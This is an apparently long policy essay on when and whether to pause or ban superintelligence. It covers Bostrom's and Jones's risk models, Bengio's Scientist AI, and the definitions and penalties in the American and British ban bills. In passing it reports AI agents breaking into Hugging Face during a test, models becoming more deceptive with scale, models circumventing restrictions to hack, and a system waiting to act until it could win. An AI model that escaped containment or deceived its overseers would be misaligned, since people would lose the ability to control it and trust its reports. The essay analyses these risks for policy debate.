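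Bostrom's most practical result is that the best pause usually comes once developers have AGI but have not yet deployed it widely, and lasts for months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, he even finds it better to reach that point sooner, and he sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before AGI exists, safety researchers can only study weaker systems. Once developers have it, researchers can study the AGI itself, and Bostrom expects several weeks or months of very fast progress before the easy discoveries run out.

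Developers could use tests to decide when to end the pause. In the version of the model with tests, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a disaster. A system with a 20% risk would pass four out of five tests on average, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, and developers should launch early only after repeated passes.

This plan assumes that the danger begins at launch, but a system capable of killing everyone might escape while researchers are still studying it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test. The plan also requires someone to stop at the right moment. Bostrom says a developer could do this by giving up its lead over competitors, but he thinks any current lead is only a few months. Even if he is right that developers should hurry to AGI, those who do may be unable to stop when they get there.

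A pause could also fail to reduce the risk. Bostrom lists 14 ways it could backfire. For example, chips and algorithms might keep improving while developers waited, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended.

Even people now alive have different interests in how long to wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are worse off would favour speed, since the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain. He rejects the opposite view, that 70 years or so is a full life and more adds little, which would favour the young and a longer wait. He thinks extra years after 70 seem less valuable mainly when people spend them in poor health.

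*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* received a hostile response from some people who worry about AI risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. A commenter on the forum LessWrong predicts that people will quote the paper's surgery comparison in support of acceleration, even though the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom does say in the paper that it implies no particular policy. In a foreword to the forum version, he adds that he had planned to analyse existential risk from an impersonal perspective as well, but left that out because of length. The commenter is right about how people are likely to use the paper, and the missing impersonal analysis matters a great deal because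 Bostrom's own 2003 argument favours safety so strongly.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher incomes. His answer depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling, and even an infinite income would make most Americans only somewhat better off.

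In his first model, each year that people use AI raises their incomes by a proportion *g* and carries a chance δ of extinction. They should keep using it until a year of life is worth *g*/δ times a year's consumption. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio of life's value to consumption starts at around 6.

If *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, they should stop when the ratio reaches 10. With γ at 1, the ratio rises so slowly that they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% total risk of extinction. If δ is 2%, they should stop at a ratio of 5. The ratio is already higher than that, so they should not use the AI at all.

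Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies very little risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a lot. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both change people's chance of being alive, and that extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra dollars. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. At that value, the acceptable risk under Jones's formula would be about 10% for growth alone and about 34% if AI also halved the death rate.

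Giving the future more weight does not always make people more cautious in this model. With γ at 3 and very little discounting, the highest extinction risk people would accept for an infinite income falls to 0.9%. But if AI also halves the death rate, that limit rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. Jones warns that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, although many think the risk of extinction is worse.

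The result above 90% also depends on the assumption that death rates would never fall without this AI, and Bostrom's 97% relies on a similar one. If people can live longer some other way, much of the reward for taking the risk disappears.

### Cures from narrow systems

Medicine was improving long before AI. Suleyman says that life expectancy has risen from 30 to 75 in the past 250 years. Malaria and tuberculosis still kill nearly two million people a year, although doctors can cure both, so preventing those deaths depends more on money and clinics than on new ideas. Ageing is different, because nobody knows how to reverse it. In an example Bostrom gives, if people became confident that a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would mean fewer deaths than waiting ten years would now.

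A narrow system might help to find such a treatment. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on about 2,300 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped *E. coli* bacteria from growing. The model learned which chemical features were associated with stopping growth and ranked thousands of other molecules. The researchers tested the most promising ones and found that halicin, which other scientists had studied as a diabetes drug, killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria. The model did this one task far faster than any chemist could, but it could do nothing else.

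Halicin also shows the limits of this approach, because a promising molecule must still go through years of safety studies and clinical trials before it can become a medicine. A superintelligence might choose better molecules and design better trials, but it would still need five years to learn what a drug does to people over five years, unless it could predict the effects well enough to replace the trial.

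Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" would extend the narrow approach to whole fields such as medicine and energy. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040, partly because AI would help design materials and batteries. Keeping such systems within one field may be harder than this suggests. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a narrow purpose, but it works by coordinating general-purpose language models, including one from OpenAI. Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, work and cope with daily life, which would require a fairly general system.

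### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio proposes keeping an AI's general knowledge but removing its agency, which means its ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Developers would train both parts to estimate what is true, whereas they train current models to imitate and please people.

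The system would not have to choose a single theory. It would combine them according to how well the data support each one:

*P*(answer) = Σ *P*(answer | theory) · *P*(theory | data).

Suppose two theories could explain a disease, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A drug has an 80% chance of working if the first is true and a 10% chance if the second is. The system would calculate the drug's chance of success as 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. It could also identify an experiment for which the theories predict different results. People would then run the experiment and add the result to the data, so the research would not need an AI that acts on its own.

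Bengio and colleagues expect scientists to use the system in this way for research, including medical research. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. The limit would have to be very low, because agents that took a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, would cause about one serious harm a day on average.

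They also propose several ways to stop the system from developing goals of its own. Its training would not reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. A prediction can still influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote, so users could ask about an imagined world where the system does not exist or has no effect. The system would then have no reason to choose answers for their consequences.

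Bengio and colleagues argue that this design would become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has one best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. By contrast, experiments suggest that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation. But the best solution is safe only if the designers have set the right training problem. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so its safety claims are predictions about a system that did not yet exist.

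### Whether these substitutes would be good enough

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that agents tend to outcompete tools. An agent can decide what to study, run its own experiments and learn from the results, while a tool has to wait for people. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to build agents even if tools were safer. Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this.

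The advantage of agents over tools varies by field. An agent's speed would help greatly in writing software, but much less in a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. Tools may come closest to matching agents in medicine, which strengthens the case for substitutes because medicine provides most of the argument for accepting a high risk.

Like any system that only answers questions, a Scientist AI would become an agent if someone connected it to a program that acts on its answers. Bengio and colleagues propose safeguards against hidden goals in the system, but these would do little to stop someone with a copy from deliberately misusing it. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI to help build superintelligence more safely, so it may be as much a route to superintelligence as a substitute for it.

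Some problems may need an AI with general ability. Ageing affects every organ, and a treatment that helps one may harm another. Advice on how to prevent a war requires knowledge of history, weapons, economics and the people involved. This is a serious objection to relying on narrow systems, but a weaker one to relying on a Scientist AI, which would have broad knowledge. A good enough Scientist AI might count as a superintelligence if the definition mentions only ability. The benefits may well require knowledge beyond any person's, but it is much less clear that they require a system that acts on its own, and most of the danger of losing control comes from AI acting on its own.

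A substitute could be slower than superintelligence and still be the better choice. If it carried little risk and produced the same cures later, each year of delay would be about as bad for people now alive as a 0.75 percentage point increase in the risk of everyone being killed. The substitute would therefore be better than a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone if it took no more than about 13 years longer. If that chance were 1%, the limit would be about 16 months. Both limits would be much longer if future generations were counted.

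## What exactly a ban would forbid

A law that banned superintelligence but allowed narrow medical systems or Bengio's Scientist AI would need a definition of superintelligence that excludes them. Legislators could define superintelligence by how its abilities compare with people's, or by the harm it could do. They could also ban traits that might lead to it, or restrict any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI may exceed people. The main American bill uses all of these methods except OpenAI's, and the main British one relies mostly on potential harm.

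Legislators cannot rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence". In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. A ban that used the term his way would cover all artificial intelligence, including spam filters.

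### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI development, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

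The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Democrats then won both chambers in November, but both versions of the bill were still in committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

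According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The sponsors narrowed the bill's comparison between AI and people before introducing it. On 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, described the bill as forthcoming. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarised its contents. The table compares that summary with their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

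| Part of the definition | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" people | "exceeds" people |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that fall short | Included if they "can easily be modified" to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Harm | Disempowering humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

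The earlier wording describes AGI, so the bill would have permanently banned AGI while calling it superintelligence. Whether the ban covered AGI already mattered on the day of the announcement, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Under the later wording, OpenAI could call Astra an AGI and still deny that the ban covers it.

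The word "exceeds" narrows the ban less than it seems to, because neither version specifies which people the AI has to exceed. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks and beats the median adult on 80, the median professional on 55 and the best person in the world on 15. It exceeds human performance on most tasks by the first two comparisons but not by the third. If a court chose the median adult as the comparison, the ban would still cover systems that many researchers would call AGI but not superintelligence.

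The result also depends on how evaluators divide abilities into domains. An AI that programs brilliantly but has few other talents would gain one point if they counted programming as one domain, but might gain ten if they counted web design, databases, security and so on separately. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that no technical threshold for superintelligence is universally accepted, so a court could not simply adopt one from experts.

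Legislators could borrow the stricter wording of the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform all humans significantly on essentially all cognitive tasks. Tegmark's extreme example in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, a group of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together, would certainly count. The stricter wording would exclude present systems and leave much less to argue about. But an AI could be superhuman at hacking, persuasion and military planning long before it met that definition, and by the time it did, it might be too late to enforce the ban.

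The phrase about easy modification might have covered a system that answers questions but becomes an agent when someone adds a short program. The phrase doesn't appear in the later release or in Stan's account of the bill's text. If the sponsors dropped it, they made the definition clearer, but also made it easier for a developer to build a system just outside it and leave the last step to customers.

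### Defining superintelligence by the harm it could do

The British bill defines superintelligence without comparing AI with people. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, the bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned.

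A program is a superintelligence under the bill only if it meets both parts of this definition. A program that helped a terrorist design a poison could seriously damage national security, but it would not do so by displacing or subverting the authorities. A program that helped drivers escape parking fines might circumvent an authority without endangering the country.

This definition fits the fear behind the ban better than any measure of intelligence. It would cover a system that wrote bad poetry but could take control of police and military networks. It could also cover a million copies of a human-level system, if "system" includes all the copies working together.

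The weakness of this definition is that nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. Evaluators can measure how well a model hacks computers or persuades people in a simulation, but they cannot let it try to overthrow a government. A court would have to infer that ability from the narrower ones, and a developer could find an expert to dispute the inference.

Whether a system legally counts as a superintelligence also depends on the defences around it. A model that could subvert a badly defended government would no longer qualify once that government improved its security. This is partly reasonable, because better defences make the model less dangerous. But a developer would need to know a lot about the state's secret weaknesses to tell whether its own product was legal.

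Sobel's bill has little prospect of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP outside the government. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government did not think a ban was the right approach. According to another commentary on Mondaq, the bill was unlikely to go much further without government backing. The Commons scheduled its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. Private members' bills often run out of time on a Friday, and a single MP can then block one by calling out an objection. It is unclear whether MPs debated Sobel's bill that day.

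### What each bill means by a precursor

Both bills are meant to apply before anyone has built a superintelligence, but "precursor" means something different in each. In Sobel's bill, a precursor is a resource or input that someone could use to develop superintelligence. The government would monitor and restrict precursors to keep them from contributing materially to its development. Advanced chips and large data centres are the obvious candidates.

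In the American bill, a precursor is something the AI itself can do. Any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence counts as a precursor, and the bill names six such traits. News reports identify five of them. Schlangen, in Reason, gives two, which are automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and getting round restrictions and hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

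Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. The much stricter text that Schlangen cites forbids anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the traits, including for use inside a company.

Limits on inputs are easier to enforce than limits on traits, because an inspector can count chips before training starts, whereas a developer may discover a model's traits only after training it. But the same chips can train a weather model, so restricting inputs can obstruct research that has nothing to do with superintelligence. A ban based on traits would cover a model that can hack without affecting weather models, but it is difficult to decide how much of a trait is too much.

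The capacity to deceive people is an example of the problem. In 2019 a poker program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player Texas hold'em, partly by bluffing. Bluffing is deception, but Pluribus was no more likely than a chess engine to lead to superintelligence. The bill would still ban Pluribus unless a court read "could lead to" as a real limit on the list.

### Whether the bill outlaws AI that people already use

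Schlangen's main objection concerns the most capable systems now in use. In their September release, the sponsors said that AI models can already circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the traits the bill lists. He allows that people could argue about whether the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic means AI has "greatly" accelerated research. But the bill also covers a capacity to "automate" research, without the qualifier "greatly".

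A developer could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, which no model yet does. A court might agree, since it would interpret the bill's text and need not adopt a phrase from a press release. But anyone who risks up to 20 years in prison if a court disagrees will probably stop work well before automating the whole process. So even if Schlangen is wrong about what the bill forbids, it would probably still deter the work he describes.

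The sponsors may not consider this a fault. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. Only existing capabilities can be halted immediately, so he evidently means the bill to affect current models. He also told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs.

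They argue for acting early because a ban on superintelligence alone could take effect only when a developer already had a superintelligent system. Officials would then have to destroy a system that might be able to stop them. They might also have little warning. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI automates AI research, software could improve without waiting for new factories, possibly too fast for society to prepare.

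This is a good argument for including the automation of AI research, but it applies much less to the other traits. Helping to design a biological weapon is terrible, but it is not obviously a step towards superintelligence, and a government could ban it under another law. The list would be easier to defend if it contained only research automation, self-modification and perhaps hacking, each defined by a level of ability that an evaluator could test.

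The bill also has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that developers could repair some models and keep them. This conflicts with a ban on possession, since a developer would have to possess the model while repairing it. Outside evaluators would face the same problem, because testing whether a model can hack requires access to a model that might be able to. The law would need clear exceptions for both.

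### Casar's narrower ban

In early November, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. *Reason* found that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

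What the ban would cover depends largely on how he defines the term. Common Dreams applies it only to improvement without human input. No developer has reached that point, so a ban using that definition would not affect present work. But a company could probably avoid the ban indefinitely by having an employee approve each step. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, all under human supervision.

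If Casar instead banned AI that greatly accelerates research, the law would be harder to evade and might apply to Anthropic immediately. METR's estimates of the speed-up vary so widely that Anthropic would be breaking a legal limit of 1.5 times the earlier pace according to some analyses but not others.

A limit on how much of its AI research a company may hand over to AI might work better than a general list of precursors, because it targets the precursor that could make the others arrive too quickly to regulate. A bill could, for example, forbid developers to let AI lead more than half of that research, though inspectors would have to agree on what counts as leading. The limit would leave hospitals, universities and most businesses free to use AI as they do now.

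### The pause above 10^25 operations

Separately from the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on any system whose training took at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. According to The Standard, until the pause ended, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further for a particular purpose) a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public.

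Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they begin. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of words or parts of words it trains on. The model performs about two operations per value to process each piece of text and about four more to work out how the values should change. Meta's Llama 3.1, which the company released in July 2024, has 405 billion values and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text. The formula gives

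6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

nearly four times the threshold.

So the pause would cover Llama 3.1, which was already more than two years old when Sanders introduced the bill. The model has open weights, and anyone can download and alter it. People could keep using it under the pause, but a university that fine-tuned it to summarise medical records would be breaking the law, even if the fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the original computation. Read literally, the pause would also stop Meta from fixing a fault in the model.

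The European Union's AI Act uses the same number more cautiously. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk but lets the work continue. Compute suits this purpose well because it is an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, even though it is a poor measure of whether a model is dangerous.

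A computation threshold also becomes less accurate with time. Suppose researchers find ways to reach the same ability each year with a third of the previous year's computation. After three years, an ability that used to take 10^25 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^23, and the pause would not cover it unless the department had lowered the threshold. But each reduction would also cover more models that nobody worries about.

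The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Full staffing is a strange condition for ending a pause, because government departments nearly always have vacancies and a president who wanted the pause to continue could decline to fill the posts.

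### Who could be punished

Individuals who broke the bill's prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill also provides for fines and ten-year bans from the AI industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that cancels the company's charter and forces it to dissolve.

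Schlangen also criticises the penalties for covering reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Developers often cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do. An engineer who suspected that the next training run might produce a model skilled at hacking, and went ahead anyway, could be guilty without wanting that result.

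The sponsors chose recklessness because almost nobody who builds superintelligence will intend to lose control of it, so a law that punished only intent would apply to hardly anyone. But recklessness is a much harsher standard when the forbidden thing is vague. If the bill set an exact limit on a model's hacking ability, an engineer could test for it during training and stop. As it stands, the engineer has to guess both what the model will be able to do and whether a court will think it matters.

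Banning possession and funding would extend the law well beyond laboratories. Somebody who downloaded an open-weight model before the law passed could possess a banned system, and an investment fund that bought shares in an AI company might be funding one. There are good reasons to include possession, because the ban would otherwise be nearly useless against stolen or copied weights. But people would need time and a safe way to delete what they already had.

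### OpenAI's moving limit

The proposal OpenAI published on 30 November would limit superintelligence rather than ban it. Perplexity and other evaluations would determine when a developer has to stop for an examination. At the first threshold, whether the developer may continue would depend on monitorability.

Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It measures how well a model predicts text, and developers already track it during training. The score usually improves smoothly as they add data and computation, so they can anticipate when a model will reach a threshold. Unlike an exam, the test doesn't become too easy, since there is always more text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed the idea a week earlier and published the company's own scores.

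The scores are comparable only if every developer measures the same text in the same way. Models divide text into pieces, and perplexity is an average per piece. Suppose that one model has a perplexity of 8 and its pieces average four characters, while another has a perplexity of 6 and its pieces average three. The second looks better. To compare them fairly, convert each score to bits of uncertainty per character:

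log₂ 8 / 4 = 0.75, and log₂ 6 / 3 ≈ 0.86.

Lower is better, so the first model predicts text more accurately. A standard test would easily solve this problem, although its text would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

Perplexity is less suited to measuring how far AI exceeds human ability. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, even when they could barely hold a conversation. OpenAI would therefore have to base a perplexity limit on something other than human performance.

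Perplexity also misses some of what makes a model dangerous. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to reason and use tools, which can make it much more capable without improving its predictions. They can also use more computation for each answer or run more copies. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different risks, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations too. A developer that wanted to stay under the limit would also have a reason to report a worse perplexity than its model achieved.

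Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. The proposal also gives no measure of monitorability. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, which is a good reason for a proposal to leave the limit open. But a law would have to set one, and the proposal forbids nothing until someone chooses a limit and an inspector.

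### Four systems under five definitions

The table applies each definition to a chess engine, GPT-6 Astra, Llama 3.1 and a hypothetical agent that can do AI research without help. The definitions based on ability, traits and compute use the American bill's wording, the one based on harm uses Sobel's, and the one based on a moving limit uses OpenAI's proposal.

| Definition | Chess engine | GPT-6 Astra | Llama 3.1 | AI research agent |
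|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds people in most domains | Not covered | Depends on which people | Probably not covered | Covered only if it is good at much else |
| Could do serious harm by subverting authorities | Not covered | Hard to prove | Not covered | Covered only if it could do this itself |
| Has a precursor trait | Not covered | Probably covered | Possibly covered, for deception | Covered |
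| Training took 10^25 operations or more | Not covered | Almost certainly covered | Covered | Covered if the model behind it is |
| Exceeds OpenAI's limit | Perplexity does not apply | Depends on the limit | Almost certainly below any new limit | Depends on the limit |

None of the five definitions covers the chess engine, so even the broad ones avoid the silliest result, although Pluribus shows that they might cover a program that plays a different game. Llama 3.1 is the best evidence that compute alone is too crude a measure to justify a ban. The pause would cover it, even though it is an old model that almost nobody expects to escape human control.

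Astra is the most contested case. A definition that compares systems with people might cover it, depending on whom a court chose as the standard, and a definition that lists traits probably would. A legislator who wants to ban only future systems should dislike both results, but one who thinks, as Sanders does, that the break-ins of 2026 already justified a halt might accept them.

The research agent is the system that most worries people who fear an intelligence explosion, and the list of traits is the only definition that clearly covers it. The agent might be bad at most human jobs and unable to subvert anyone, yet still build a system that could do both. Sobel's bill might cover it indirectly, by letting the government restrict it as an input to superintelligence. The research agent is therefore the best argument for some kind of precursor rule, despite the flaws in the American one.

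Three other American proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, avoid defining superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Officials could respond to what a model did in tests without having to decide whether it was smarter than people. But approval before release would not be enough, because a developer could use a research agent for years without releasing it. The Sanders and Casar bill, though vague, does cover deployment inside a company.

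## Whether the law should forbid it

As of December 2026, no major jurisdiction appears to prohibit building superintelligence. Neither the American nor the British bill has become law, and existing laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to assess risks and report them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require a similar plan and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has banned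 particular uses of AI, such as therapy by chatbot and hiring software that discriminates.

These laws require much less of a company that sells nothing. Most of the European duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which has no confirmed product, might therefore avoid most of the duties that OpenAI has under these laws.

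Forbidding superintelligence would require a new law. A prosecutor could in theory charge a developer with a general offence such as reckless endangerment, but would have to prove a serious risk of death beyond reasonable doubt, and researchers' estimates of that risk range from under 0.01% to about 50%.

### From wrong to unlawful

Even if building superintelligence soon would be wrong, it doesn't follow that it should be a crime. Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong, but hardly anyone thinks it should be illegal. Criminal laws cost money to enforce, sometimes lead to the punishment of innocent people, and deter useful activities close to the forbidden one. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that the state should prevent this wrong.

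John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He counted "a definite risk of damage" as well as damage itself, so developers cannot use his principle to oppose a ban merely because their systems have not killed anyone. Courts punish drunk drivers for the risk they create, even when they get home safely. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) adds rules for deciding which risks the state may forbid. The graver the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to justify a ban, and the more valuable the activity, the more risk the state should tolerate.

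Extinction is about as grave as a harm can be, so Feinberg's first rule would allow a ban even if the probability were low. His second rule favours the developers, since superintelligence might be enormously valuable. The harm principle therefore permits a ban, but it doesn't follow that a ban would be wise. Mill's word "definite" is also a problem for supporters of a ban, because nobody can calculate the risk.

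The precautionary principle applies to risks that nobody can calculate. Under the version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a similar uncertainty about AI in a November 2026 letter to the prime minister. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

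Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution applied consistently would forbid everything, including precautions, which carry risks of their own. A ban on superintelligence, for example, might leave people to die of diseases that the technology would have cured. Stephen Gardiner answers in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the principle to cases that meet three conditions taken from John Rawls: nobody has reliable probabilities, the risky option could end in an unacceptable outcome, and people have relatively little to gain beyond what the safer option guarantees. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

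The condition about gains is the hardest one for a ban to meet. A healthy young person who expects narrower AI to find most of the same cures has fairly little to gain from superintelligence, but someone dying of motor neurone disease may have everything to gain. Precaution therefore supports a delay of a few years much better than a permanent ban, because people give up less by waiting.

### When nobody is left to sue

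Instead of forbidding a risky activity, the law can let people go ahead and make them pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that this works badly when the people responsible cannot pay in full or may never face a lawsuit. If a system has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and its developer owns assets *A*, the developer expects to pay at most

*p* · min(*H*, *A*),

which is less than the expected harm *pH* whenever *H* is larger than *A*.

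Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion before going public. At $13 million per death, the value American transport officials use, a company worth that much could pay damages for about 154,000 deaths. A disaster that killed a hundred million people would cost its shareholders no more than one that killed 154,000. Lawsuits would therefore give them no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster, and no one could sue after human extinction.

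Gabriel Weil, a law professor, offers a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make developers pay for harm even when they had been careful, and require them to carry insurance. Courts would also add punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed that a developer had risked a disaster too large to compensate. If the smaller accident has a probability *q*, the extra damages should be

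*D* = *pH* / *q*.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The expected harm is one death, valued at $13 million. If smaller accidents with the same cause have a 1% chance of happening, the court should add $1.3 billion to the damages when one does. The developer would then expect to pay for the risk of the larger disaster beforehand, since it could never pay the damages afterwards.

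Weil's method would make companies more careful with the AI they sell now, but it would not work for the risks that motivate a ban. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected harm of about $1 quadrillion, or nearly ten years of world output, and no company or insurer could pay that. The method also depends on a smaller accident happening first, and a system that waited to act until it could win would not cause one.

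Developers have their own reason to want binding rules. According to NDTV Profit (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". A law would bind its rivals too. This is a good argument for legislation, but it supports a law that slows development as well as one that bans it.

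### What earlier bans achieved

In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) cites human cloning and biological weapons as examples of red lines that governments have managed to draw. He doubts that prohibition alone often stops a technology from spreading, since people can continue the work secretly or abroad. The table lists two other precedents.

| Precedent | What it forbids | Maximum penalty | Result so far |
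|---|---|---|---|
| UK Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 | Placing in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation | 10 years in prison | Nobody anywhere has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby |
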